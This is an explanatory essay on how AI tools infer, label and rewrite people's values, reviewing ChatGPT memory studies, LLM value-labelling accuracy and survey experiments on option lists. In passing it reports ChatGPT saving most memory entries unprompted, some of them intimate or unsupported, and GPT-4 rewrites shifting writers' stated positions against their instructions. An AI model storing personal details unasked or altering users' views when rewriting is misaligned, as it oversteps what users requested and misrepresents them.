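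A year later, people are making recaps for themselves. TGRT Haber's *CHATGPT özeti için Spotify Wrapped promptu girerek 2026 yılına göz atın* (2026), a Turkish news report, describes a prompt that has ChatGPT summarize a user's interests, frequent topics, personal goals and milestones from 2026. People who copy the prompt still get a fixed list of headings, but they can edit it first. Someone whose year had few milestones could ask about friendships instead.

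### What ChatGPT remembers

Unlike a yearly recap, ChatGPT's memory can influence replies every day. It stores information about a person for use in later chats. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the feature with 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who requested and donated copies of their chat histories. The histories of 65 of them contained 2,050 memory entries in total.

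Users had rarely asked for these entries. Only 84 of them, about 4%, followed a message containing a phrase such as "remember" or "add to memory", and the researchers attribute the other 96% to ChatGPT. A search for set phrases misses some requests, such as "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian", so ChatGPT's true share is probably lower, but only a little. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) searched for requests in four languages, allowing for misspellings, and still found none behind 95% of 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

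Dash and colleagues also had a language model check each entry for seven kinds of mental state, including emotions, desires, intentions and beliefs. The model found at least one in 52% of entries. These entries are usually less intimate than that sounds, because 73% of them recorded a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences. But some were very personal, such as one that noted a fear of failure over career decisions and another that began "User has been feeling lonely at times".

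The seven categories came from the researchers. ChatGPT had written the entries in free wording, so its saved memories are a large-scale example of open labelling. Free wording can describe any concern, including values that a fixed list would omit, but it does not prevent wrong guesses. One person asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana". The person may well like Nirvana, or may have been choosing a present for someone else.

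Most entries stayed closer to what people had written. A judge model classified 77% as stating or paraphrasing the user's own words and another 14% as following logically from them. The remaining 9% had weak or no support, although some may have come from uploaded files the model had no access to. The paper's headline figure of 84% is higher than the 77% because it measures overlap in wording.

An entry can match what a person wrote and still misrepresent them, for instance by recording one lonely evening as a lasting trait. Zaman and Hoque argue that this happens with health, and describe entries that record a cough or a fever as an ongoing condition. Their counts suggest that this is not the usual outcome. Symptoms made up 16% of the health information in people's chats but only 4% of the health information in memory, so ChatGPT seems to have left out most passing symptoms.

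Dash and colleagues also found far more desires than emotions in ChatGPT's memory. A profile built from such entries will contain a good deal about what someone is trying to achieve and less about how they feel day to day. Nobody has shown that ChatGPT caused this imbalance. People may mention their goals to it more often than their emotions, and the study did not compare the share of desires in memory with the share in the chats.

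OpenAI has since changed the system. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that draws on many conversations at once and updates what it has stored, so that a planned trip to Singapore is later recorded as a past one. The new version began to reach users on 4 June 2026, the same day the blogger Reece (2026) posted about reviewing what ChatGPT had remembered. Users can now read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT has stored, and say which topics it should bring up. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* describes a related feature that shows which stored information shaped a particular answer and lets users edit or delete that information.

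This gives users a better view of the profile that influences the replies they get, but it has made the profile harder to study. Zaman and Hoque report that by September 2026 ChatGPT no longer showed individual entries by default, and that data exports no longer seemed to contain them. Both memory studies depended on those exports. OpenAI's published tests of the new system measure whether ChatGPT recalls facts, follows preferences and keeps up with changes, but not whether people come to see themselves differently after reading the summary.

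### Reading a rewritten version of oneself

Some tools not only label what a person wrote but rewrite it. In cognitive reframing, a technique from therapy, people replace a harsh thought such as "I'm a failure" with a more balanced one. *Rewriting the Self* (Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI version with 28 people, 27 of them graduate students. None of the 28 reported a current mental health diagnosis. Each person wrote about a recent stressful experience. OpenAI's GPT-4o then looked for thinking traps in the account, challenged them, and rewrote the account in the first person. Participants saw only the rewritten text, so the thinking traps affected what they read but never appeared as labels.

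Participants rated their feelings and their own text, then rated them again after reading the new version.

| What participants rated | Scale | Average change | Share who changed in that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feelings | 1 to 5 | −0.61 | 61% |
| Intensity of emotion | 1 to 10 | −1.39 | 75% |
| How well the text fits who they are now | 1 to 5 | −1.29 | 68% |
| How well it fits who they want to be | 1 to 5 | +0.61 | 54% |
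| How far the text feels like their own | 1 to 5 | −1.93 | 79% |

On average, people felt better after reading the rewritten text, though they recognized themselves in it less. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the relief came from the rewriting. Some people might have calmed down just as much after waiting ten minutes and rereading their own words. It is unsurprising that people felt less ownership of a version a model wrote. The poorer fit with who they are now is more informative, because the model was told to keep each person's writing style.

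In the interviews, one participant who had described the worries and setbacks of a stressful episode in detail said the rewrite had "smoothed over all the jagged parts I wanted to keep". Another could not visit family because of a visa problem. The rewrite suggested finding ways to stay connected, which the participant dismissed as "empty talk". A third said the relentless positivity made "my dark side seem even darker". A model that looks for thinking errors tends to treat distress as something to correct, but these participants' distress was an accurate response to events.

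Others welcomed the new words. A participant who had written about a past relationship said the rewrite "gave me the word 'beneficial'", and that they had never thought of the relationship that way. This is the kind of help that Taylor and Fricker have in mind. Another was struck by the word "often" in a sentence about their feelings, because it captured a grey area that an unqualified statement would have missed.

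Both of these participants also objected strongly to other parts of their texts. The one who valued "beneficial" responded to the solutions written in the first person by asking, "Why are you trying to be me?" The one who liked "often" complained that the AI was putting words in their mouth, and would have preferred suggestions from a separate voice. The same person can accept one label and reject another within a few paragraphs, depending on the word and on whose voice it seems to be in.

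The participants also had guidance that app users often lack. A researcher asked them to highlight what helped in the text, strike out what did not and edit the rest. One person removed a promise to "commit" to embracing their identity because they did not feel confident saying it aloud. If nobody had asked them to edit the text, they might have left it in. Yang and colleagues also ran their sessions in the summer of 2024. Newer models can probably imitate a person's style better, which could make a rewrite feel more authentic whether or not it is truer.

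### Deferring to a label and rejecting it

In 2015, well before chatbots became common, Jeffrey Warshaw, Tara Matthews and colleagues interviewed people about KnowMe, a system that wrote a short personality description from a person's social media posts. Participants tended to find the descriptions accurate, sometimes uncomfortably so, and some thought the system might be right even when it differed from their own view of themselves.

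Studies of advertising categories found more resistance. Motahhare Eslami and colleagues (2018) showed 32 people what advertising systems had inferred about them. Many had assumed the systems were nearly perfect and lost confidence in them when they saw the mistakes. Samantha Hautea and colleagues (2020) interviewed people about the interests that online platforms had inferred for them, and titled their paper *That's Not Me* after this kind of reaction.

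The difference may come from how easily people can check a label. Someone whose advertising profile lists motorcycles knows at once whether they care about motorcycles. A statement that they value independence is much harder to reject, because almost everyone can remember a time when they did. Value labels resemble personality descriptions in this respect, so users will probably defer to them more than to advertising categories. The interviews can't confirm this, because the studies used different people, systems and questions. Randomized experiments that give some people false feedback can test it more directly.

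People also differ in what they think the software knows. In the reframing study, one participant was comforted that the AI could follow their thoughts, and concluded that "I'm quite a normal person". Another gave its praise no weight "because it doesn't think". The first participant may be right about being normal, but a good paraphrase isn't evidence of it, since a language model can paraphrase unusual thoughts too.

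Interviews are better at detecting when users reject a label than when they defer to one. People who reject a label know they did and can explain why, but those who have fully absorbed one may report it as something they always knew about themselves. The number of objections in these studies therefore can't show how many labels people took on without noticing.

Small samples can also miss uncommon harms. If an app seriously misled one user in 50 about what they cared about, a random sample of 20 users would include no misled users about two-thirds of the time. Across millions of users, the same rate would affect tens of thousands. Graduate students in a single session are also unlike someone who writes alone every night for a year.

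Suppose that after that year, the person who turned down the promotion tells an interviewer, "I've always been family-first." This might be true, or they might have picked up the phrase from the app. Diary entries from before they installed it would show whether they used to describe themselves that way.

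## How accurately and evenly language models assign values

Whether a label helps or misleads someone depends partly on how well it fits. Researchers can check whether a model's labels fit the person by comparing them with the person's own answers to a values questionnaire, or whether they fit the text by comparing them with the labels human readers give it. A model can do well on one comparison and badly on the other. For example, if someone describes a family party warmly but went only to keep the peace, every reader might choose the label "caring" even though that wasn't the person's reason for going.

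### Scoring the match

The simplest score is the percentage of labels that match. Some matches happen by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts them:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026), two people read 1,000 short Russian texts and chose the main value in each from Schwartz's list of ten. They agreed on 62.4% of the texts. Two people choosing at random would have agreed on about 10%, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.624 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1), or 0.58.

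For whole profiles, the usual score is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of two lists:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of values and d is the difference between a value's positions in the two lists. Identical orders score 1, unrelated orders score about 0 and reversed orders score −1. With 19 values, a correlation of 0.58 means a value's two positions typically differ by about five places. In unrelated lists, they typically differ by about eight.

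### A month of chat compared with a questionnaire

Yun and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.58 between value profiles inferred from participants' chats and the participants' own questionnaire answers. The 20 participants were aged 20 to 29 and reported 15 cultural identities. On average, they sent 159 messages over 24 days to a chatbot called Day, whose instructions were to act as a curious friend and did not mention values. Participants filled in Schwartz's questionnaire themselves, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro filled it in on their behalf, giving reasons for its answers.

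On a six-point scale, the model matched the participant's answer exactly 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. Random guesses would score about 17% and 44%. The model had clearly learned something about these people, but more than a third of its answers were off by at least two points.

The results for single values show why it helps to have more than one measure. The kappa in this table is weighted to give partial credit for near misses.

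| Value | Answers within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 79% | 0.41 |
| Benevolence (caring) | 76% | 0.33 |
| Self-direction (thought) | 75% | 0.01 |
| Humility | 59% | 0.48 |
| Tradition | 54% | 0.15 |
| Security (of society) | 54% | 0.08 |

The model's ratings of independent thought were close to most people's own ratings, but its kappa was almost zero. This is probably because most participants rated independent thought highly and the model did too, so its ratings did not distinguish people who valued it more from those who valued it less. An app that told every user they valued independent thought would rarely get a complaint, but users would learn very little from it.

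The model also consistently overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition and power. Yun and colleagues suspect that it picked up this tendency from its training data. The chats may also have contributed. Only 6% of the 2,207 topics that a model extracted from them were about culture, so the model had little evidence about tradition, and it sometimes treated silence as a lack of interest. One participant had rated a secure and stable country 5 out of 6. The model gave it a 2 because the subject had never come up, and after reading this explanation the participant said, "Wait, this one is really true." Journals could easily cause the same error because people seldom write about what they take for granted.

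Other errors came from reading too much into a detail. The model rated being wealthy as unimportant to one participant, partly because they had mentioned a cheap but good kebab. It gave another participant 6 out of 6 for avoiding shame after she joked about being "embarrassed to exist". She gave herself a 3, explaining that she didn't much care what other people thought of her.

But the questionnaire was not always right either. One participant realized they had misread some of the questions, and another thought Koreans tend to choose answers in the middle of the scale. A third gave caring for nature a 5, while the model gave it a 2, but she then conceded that she did little about it. More chats wouldn't settle whether she "values nature", because the phrase can refer to feelings or actions.

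Participants also compared the two charts without knowing which was which. Fifteen of the 20 (75%) said the questionnaire chart represented their values better, and random choices would produce a result of 15 or more only about 2% of the time. Even so, 13 of the 20 left the study convinced that AI can understand human values. Some of them may have believed this beforehand, and a model can understand someone fairly well and still do worse than a questionnaire. But many more people were convinced that AI can understand values than preferred its chart, so users' confidence in an app is a poor guide to how accurate its labels are.

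### Readers disagree about the same text

If an app company can't compare its labels with questionnaires, it might ask several people to label the same entries and treat the majority answer as correct. Epstein and colleagues show that the company could expect little agreement among them. They had 1,079 Americans rate 5,211 posts from X (formerly Twitter) on the 19 Schwartz values. After a short training, raters had to pass a test on clear-cut posts. Each then rated 30 posts, and six people rated a typical post.

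| Whose ratings a person's were compared with | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o, trained on posts that people agreed about | 0.294 |
| A model adjusted to that person | 0.334 |

These correlations understate the agreement, as Epstein and colleagues point out. Most posts express few values, so most ratings are zero. If two people each give a single point to one value, but choose different values, their correlation is slightly negative even though they agree on the other 17. If both give zeros throughout, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined and is left out of the average. The order of the rows is therefore more informative than the size of the correlations.

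People disagreed most about caring and humility. On each, the average rater was about 1.6 points from the others on a scale from 0 to 6. The gap was only 0.4 for personal security, but that value rarely appeared, and raters can easily agree that something is absent. Caring is likely to come up often in a private journal, which makes the disagreement about it more worrying.

When a post warned of a strong solar storm, one reader saw it as a public service because it told people about an important event, while another thought of the northern lights and the beauty of the earth. Both readings are reasonable, and averaging them would produce a profile that matches neither. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and stimulation, how strongly raters held the value themselves predicted how likely they were to see it in a post.

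Ratings from the trained version of GPT-4o agreed with people's ratings more than people's ratings agreed with each other. This may be because the model learned to predict the average rating, which is usually closer to any one person's rating than another person's rating is, so the result doesn't show that the model understood the posts better than people did. Predicting the average also leaves out unusual readings. To recover some of them, Epstein and colleagues asked each rater 25 extra questions about posts that tend to divide people, and used the answers to adjust the model's predictions. The predictions changed most for humility, caring and dependability, which were also the values people disagreed about most.

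A journaling app could do something similar by having each user label a few sample entries, but these raters were judging strangers' posts. Users know why they wrote their own entries, so their readings should count for more than a stranger's. They can still be mistaken, as the participant who had misread the questionnaire shows.

### Errors that lean in one direction

Some labels are better than others, even when readers disagree. Chetvergov and colleagues tested 21 language models on their Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten values. Across the 20 models that answered reliably, the first choice was right 68% of the time, and the top three included the right value 89% of the time. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, got 86% right on its first choice, so better models may greatly reduce mislabeling. When the first choice was wrong, the second or third was right two-thirds of the time, but an app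 that displays only the first choice discards them.

The models recognized some values much less reliably than others. They identified 82% of the texts about benevolence, but only 61% of those about tradition and 48% of those about universalism. When they answered "tradition", they were right 91% of the time, so they seem to have used that label only for obvious cases.

Many of the confusions also ran mainly one way:

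| Confusion | How often | How often in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism read as benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity read as security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition read as conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation read as hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

The first row means that demands for equal rights were often labelled as kindness. The last row is closer to ordinary confusion between neighbouring values, because errors in the two directions largely cancel out. Over the whole set, the share of conservation values (security, conformity and tradition) fell from 30% to 27%. By subtraction, the share of openness to change, which includes self-direction, rose by about five percentage points. Both shifts are in the same direction as the errors in the chat study, although the language, models and task were different.

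The test was probably easier than labelling a diary, because the researchers kept only texts on which two other models had chosen the same value, and then took the highest-scoring ones. But the 21 models saw only the names of the values, and definitions like those in most of the tools described earlier might have prevented some errors.

Checking one model against another is a weak safeguard, because models can agree and still be wrong about the person. *Value Faces* (2026) had 12 models rate people's values in 245 conversations. Averaged over several conversations, the models' orderings correlated at 0.81, but the models could be making the same mistakes. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) mapped the value profiles of people and models, and found that the models clustered together at the edge of the human range. A model's own profile may not affect how it labels someone else's diary, but models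 this similar are unlikely to provide independent checks.

### When a model rewrites the values

Models can also change the values in a text when they rewrite it. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) describes value homogenization as the risk that models consistently amplify some values and suppress others, strengthening dominant views and weakening alternatives. Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha (2025), in *LLMs Homogenize Values in Constructive Arguments on Value-Laden Topics*, measured this with 465 participants from India and the United States. Some wrote comments about same-sex marriage or Islam, which GPT-4 rewrote to be more constructive. The researchers compared the values in 336 pairs of original and rewritten comments, using GPT-4's labels, which two of the researchers had checked and corrected.

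| Value | Share in people's comments | Share in GPT-4's versions |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 29.6% | 42.7% |
| Benevolence | 12.1% | 21.2% |
| Security | 18.2% | 10.6% |
| Tradition | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Conformity | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The shift was largest for people whose views differed most from the model's usual tone. In comments by opponents of same-sex marriage, tradition fell from 30% to 9%. When the values in an opponent's comment changed, the position in the rewrite usually moved towards neutrality or support too, even though GPT-4's instructions included which side the writer was on.

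Part of the shift came from the request itself, because the researchers defined a constructive comment as respectful, balanced and likely to promote understanding, which favours tolerance over warnings about threats. In both countries, readers chose the rewritten version as closer to their own values about 60% of the time. But American opponents of same-sex marriage chose the human version 57% of the time. The same app may therefore please users whose values match the model's and leave out the views of others.

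The rewriting and labelling results only partly agree. Models underrepresented tradition in both tasks, but universalism became more prominent in GPT-4's rewrites and was the value models most often missed when labelling the Russian texts. A general lean towards progressive values can't explain both universalism results. An app that labels and rewrites entries therefore needs separate checks for each task.

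Models also tend to make the same points as one another. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared essays by people and models in 195 *New York Times* debates. Within a debate, 65% of people's main arguments were unique, compared with 3% of the models'. Most of the models' arguments overlapped with something a person had said, so the models mainly left out less common arguments. If journaling apps suggest reflections in the same way, users with very different lives may receive similar suggestions.

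### One hundred journal entries

Such errors can combine. Suppose someone writes 100 entries, of which 40 are about self-direction, 30 about benevolence, 10 about tradition and 20 about spiritual meaning. The app's list has only the first three values, and the model must assign one of them to every entry. It labels half of the tradition entries as self-direction. It splits the spiritual entries evenly between benevolence and tradition, because some mention compassion and others mention prayers the writer learned as a child.

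| | What the person wrote about | Model must choose a value | "None of these", used perfectly | "None of these", used for half the spiritual entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 40 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Benevolence | 30 | 40 | 30 | 35 |
| Tradition | 10 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Spiritual meaning | 20 | not on the list | not on the list | not on the list |
| None of these | – | – | 20 | 10 |

The user would see the profile in the second column of numbers: 45, 40 and 15. A value that accounted for a fifth of the journal is missing, and nothing on the chart indicates this. The model missed half of the entries about tradition but labeled ten spiritual entries as tradition, so tradition looks more important than it is. The app might suggest articles about family customs to someone who had been writing about God.

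A standard accuracy test could miss most of these errors. If the company tested the model only on the 80 entries that fit the list, the model would label 75 of them correctly, or 94%. Across all 100 entries in the journal, its accuracy is 75%.

The model's mistakes with tradition are worse here than in the Russian tests, where models missed about 40% of tradition texts and often chose conformity instead. But the forced choice is realistic. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), a cross-cultural study, has GPT-5.4 assign each value that participants selected to exactly one of ten Schwartz values, with no option to say that a value doesn't fit.

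Adding "none of these" would show the user that the list doesn't cover 20 of their entries, but someone would still have to read those entries to find what they have in common and name it. The other error would also remain. The count for tradition would drop to 5, half its true figure, because it would no longer include spiritual entries. If the model used the option for only half of the spiritual entries, the count would be the correct 10, but five of those ten entries would be mislabeled.

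Models may also answer "none" too often. While building their test, Chetvergov and colleagues let GPT-4.1-mini answer "none" for texts that another model had already matched to a value. It did so for 12% of the texts matched to security and 31% of those matched to stimulation. Some of these answers were probably right, since many sentences express no value. A company would need to check a sample of "none" entries by hand to find out whether they were correct or the model had missed a value.

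### Why more entries don't always help

Random errors in a model's scores tend to average out over a year of writing. If its rating for caring is typically one point too high or too low, with equal chances of each, the average over 100 entries will typically be off by about 0.1 points. Averaging doesn't remove a systematic error, which has a consistent direction. If the model rates tradition half a point too low every time, the average will still be half a point too low after 1,000 entries.

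The example contains both kinds of error. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of missing each entry about tradition. With ten such entries, it will usually miss between two and eight, so the share it misses depends heavily on luck. With 100, it will usually miss between 40 and 60. The user's chart becomes steadier as the journal grows, which may make it look more trustworthy, but it still leaves out about half of what they wrote about tradition. The number of misread entries also keeps growing, and each one can influence what the app suggests next.

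Errors in label counts may also fail to cancel out, even when the model is equally likely to mistake either value for the other. Suppose a journal has 80 entries about achievement and 20 about caring, and the model mistakes one for the other 10% of the time. Achievement loses eight entries and gains two, so the profile shows 74 and 26. Such errors understate common values and overstate rare ones, and adding more entries doesn't correct this.

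A company can correct for errors like these if it knows how often its model mistakes each value for each of the others. But Chetvergov and colleagues found that these rates varied greatly between models. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labeled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, while Gemma-4-26B made most of the common confusions much less often. A correction worked out for one model could therefore make another's profiles less accurate. If an app switched models, a user's chart could also show a change in their values that was caused only by the switch.

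## Experiments on what a list of options makes people notice

Even when a label fits its entry perfectly, the list it came from may influence what the writer thinks about next. Pollsters and psychologists tested such effects decades before language models existed. They asked similar groups of people the same question with and without a list of options, or with a longer and a shorter list, and compared the answers.

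### Work values with and without a list

In 1979, the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser published an experiment on what people most want from a job. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) gives the wording and results. One group answered in their own words, and a comparable group chose from a card with five options. The researchers sorted the open answers into categories, some of which matched the options on the card.

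| What people most prefer in a job | With the card | In their own words |
|---|---|---|
| Important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% ("stimulating work") |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% ("opportunity for promotion") |
| High income | 12.4% | almost the same |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | almost the same |
| Short hours, lots of free time | 3.0% | somewhat lower |
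| Satisfaction, liking the job | not on the card | 17.0% |
| Pleasant or enjoyable work | not on the card | 15.4% |
| Work conditions | not on the card | 14.9% |

Nearly 60% of the open answers fell outside the five options, but only about 1% of people with the card gave an answer that wasn't on it. Those who cared about something else mostly picked one of the five.

This doesn't prove that the card changed what people wanted. Someone who would have said "I want to enjoy my work" could reasonably choose "a feeling of accomplishment" as the nearest option. Stimulating work, satisfaction and enjoyment add up to 53.7% of the open answers, not far below the 59.1% who chose accomplishment from the card. Advancement is harder to explain this way, because hardly anyone mentioned promotion unprompted, yet about one person in six chose advancement when the card listed it.

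The original card may have been poor, so Schuman and Presser wrote a new list based on people's own answers and ran the experiment twice more. The new list still covered only 58% of the open answers, and the two groups still differed on the options they had in common. Designers of a journaling app could therefore base their list on real diaries and still leave out much of what people would say for themselves.

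Letting people give answers that aren't on a list may do little to reduce the list's influence. After the 2008 American presidential election, pollsters asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that 58% chose the economy when they heard it among five options, while 35% named it when given no list. Voters who heard the five options could name a different issue, but only 8% did, compared with 43% of those given no list.

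Schuman and Jacqueline Scott had already run a more extreme test in 1987. They asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, and only about 2% named the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalized abortion or pollution. They read those four problems to another group and invited people to name a different one if they preferred. In that group, 60% chose one of the four.

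This large shift may have occurred because the list reminded people of problems they had overlooked, or because people assumed the interviewer wanted an answer from the list and politely gave one. The survey results can't separate these two explanations. Only the first is an effect on attention, and it matters more for a diary, where there is no interviewer to please.

### The case for closed questions

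Open answers also have problems. A person who says "good pay" could mean a high wage or a steady one, and a list can make them specify which. Kalton and Schuman report indirect evidence that a well-made closed question sometimes classifies people more accurately than an open one. In a later book, quoted in Effortmark's *Book review*, Schuman and Presser conclude that their results do not strongly support the view that open questions are better. They add that the wording of an open question can also unintentionally constrain the answers. A question such as "What did you achieve today?" will lead people to write a lot about achievement, even though it lists no options.

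Geer (1988), in *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?*, found that almost everyone answers open questions, and that the few who don't seem uninterested in the subject rather than unable to reply. This is evidence against another of the critics' suspicions, that open questions mainly measure how articulate people are. An experiment in Geer (1991), *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, found that open answers do, on balance, reflect people's important concerns.

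A list can also be good without being complete. Salganik's *Wiki surveys* describes an online survey that New York City ran in 2010 to collect ideas for a greener city. Residents repeatedly chose between two ideas and could add their own. The city supplied 25 ideas and residents contributed 464, including eight of the ten that eventually scored highest. Residents' ideas so outnumbered the city's that they would have taken about nine of the top ten places by chance, if the city had approved them all. An idea from the city's list was therefore more likely to reach the top ten than a resident's suggestion, even though the list lacked most of the best ideas.

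### The car that won't start

The surveys compare a list with no list. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice that a list is incomplete. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system could fail into branches. Theirs showed why a car might fail to start, with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh for all other problems. Students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Some students saw a diagram missing three of the six named branches. Their instructions said the categories probably didn't cover everything, which was why there was an "other" branch.

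Students who noticed the gap should have put the missing problems under "other". The figures come from *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), which also covers a repeat of the study with professional mechanics.

| Who, and which branches were missing | "Other" with the full diagram | "Other" with the short diagram | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
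| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

With the first short diagram, the missing branches accounted for 39 of every 100 failures, and students moved only about six of those into "other". They assigned the rest to the branches they could see, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. In a second study, people who saw a short diagram also thought cars were less likely to fail to start.

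The mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, moved about 41% of the missing failures into "other", compared with 16% for students who saw the same short diagram. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students to what the diagram left out, but the difference suggests that knowing a subject well helps people notice what a list omits. The difference is uncertain because only 29 mechanics took part.

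Psychologists have since argued about the cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations:

- Problems that aren't on the diagram are harder to bring to mind (availability).
- People aren't sure which branch a problem belongs to, and put it under one they can see (ambiguity).
- People trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important (credibility).

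They found that availability had a broad effect and that ambiguity added to it, but they could not attribute any of the error to credibility. If the same is true of personal writing, telling users that a list of values is imperfect will do little, because excessive trust in the list isn't the main problem.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggest a different explanation, that people start by giving every listed category an equal share, then adjust too little for what they know. Each category would start at about 14% with seven branches and 25% with four, so "Other" would start 1.75 times as high on the short diagram. This is close to the result for the first short diagram, where "Other" was 1.8 times as high, but it was 2.9 times as high on the second, so equal starting shares can't fully explain the effect. Fox and Clemen found that the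 bias shrinks as people learn more about a subject, although even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of a related 2003 study, supports the general effect but found that it depends on context more than expected.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when the diagram showed it as two branches. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) turned this into a general rule that spelling out what a possibility includes makes it seem more likely. The rule has exceptions. When Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski varied how typical the spelled-out examples were, their results contradicted the theory's prediction. Still, a chart with two bars for self-direction, as in Schwartz's refined list, could make independence look like a bigger part of someone's life than a chart with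 one.

These experiments tested estimates of facts. A car has a limited number of parts, and the students' estimates could be compared with an answer from the full diagram. There is no full diagram of what a person cares about, but the chart in a values app resembles the short diagram in that the listed values fill all the space.

### Reasons that are easy to say

Open questions may also direct attention. Economists increasingly use them to learn why people act as they do (see the review by Haaland, Roth and colleagues, 2026), but experiments by the psychologist Timothy Wilson suggest that explaining a preference can change it.

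In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues had 43 female students look at five posters. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as one of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half of the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their degree and career plans. All the students then rated the posters and chose one to take home, without the experimenter seeing which.

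Of the students who hadn't given reasons, 95% took a painting, compared with 64% of those who had. About three weeks later, a researcher phoned to ask whether they had hung the poster up, whether they planned to keep it and how much they liked it. The students who had given reasons were less satisfied, by roughly half a standard deviation.

Wilson and colleagues think it is easier to say what is good about a funny cat poster than about a Monet. Students gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, while their reasons about the paintings were more evenly divided. They then adopted the opinion that their reasons implied, but returned to their original taste once the reasons had faded.

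Students who gave reasons but chose a painting anyway were also somewhat less satisfied than the others. This fits this account less well, since their choice hadn't changed, but the groups were too small to support a strong conclusion. Effects also seemed weaker among students who had taken more art courses.

*Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) reports two earlier experiments that support the same conclusion. In the first, 49 students tasted strawberry jams, and those who analyzed their reasons for liking or disliking the jams agreed less with expert tasters. That may be harmless, since people are entitled to like a jam that experts don't. In the second, 243 students chose among college courses. Some gave reasons, while others rated every course on every attribute, which is closer to using a fixed list. Both groups' choices agreed less with the opinions of students who had taken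 the courses.

The poster study is small, and the best large replication concerns a related effect called verbal overshadowing, in which describing a face makes it harder to recognize. In 2014, a group of laboratories repeated an experiment in which people watched a video of a bank robbery. Describing the robber shortly before seeing a line-up reduced correct identifications by about 16 percentage points. When people described the robber straight after the video and saw the line-up 20 minutes later, the reduction was about 4 points. Describing something can interfere with other knowledge of it, but the size of the effect depends heavily on timing.

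This problem affects open labelling as well as fixed lists. A writer who explains why an evening in the garden mattered may settle on "quality time with my brother" because the phrase is familiar, even if the silence was the best part. A fixed list makes some explanations even easier to give by supplying the words. Wilson and colleagues note that focusing on a feeling without explaining it doesn't disrupt attitudes in the same way, so "How did that feel?" may be a safer prompt than "Why did that matter to you?"

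### Naming a feeling

Many apps ask that question, and there is good evidence that answering it can help. A 2018 review by Jared Torre and Matthew Lieberman concludes that putting feelings into words, called affect labelling, tends to reduce emotional reactions even when people aren't trying to calm down. In a 2007 brain-imaging study led by Lieberman, people looked at angry or frightened faces and chose which of two words matched the emotion. The amygdala, a brain region involved in responding to threats, was less active than when they chose a name that matched the person's gender.

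Katharina Kircanski, Lieberman and Michelle Craske (2012) studied 88 people who were afraid of spiders. Some described their fear aloud as they approached a live tarantula, while others tried to think about it differently, distracted themselves or simply approached. A week later, the people who had described their fear sweated less near a tarantula than the other groups, although they didn't report less fear. They had made up their own sentences, so the benefit doesn't require a list. The brain-imaging study shows a similar but smaller effect with a list of just two words.

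Erik Nook, Ajay Satpute and Kevin Ochsner (2021) found that naming emotions can make them harder to manage. They showed 80 people upsetting pictures and assigned them to look at the pictures, name their emotions, reinterpret the pictures in a less upsetting way, or name their emotions and then reinterpret. Reinterpreting reduced distress less when people had named their emotions first. A second study, with 60 people, found that naming also interfered with accepting a feeling without judging it. The researchers suggest that naming a feeling makes it more definite, which makes it harder to see the situation in another way.

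The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Naming a feeling can be better than doing nothing about it and still make the feeling harder to reframe afterward. Journaling apps often identify an emotion or a thinking trap and then invite the user to reframe it. Nook and colleagues' results suggest that this order could weaken the exercise. But their participants had only seconds with each picture, and someone who names a feeling and reconsiders it days later may not have this difficulty.

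### When software does the choosing

In nearly all of these experiments, people chose an option or answered in their own words, usually in a single session. An AI tool instead chooses a label for what someone has already written, and does so again on later days. Each of these differences could weaken or strengthen the effect.

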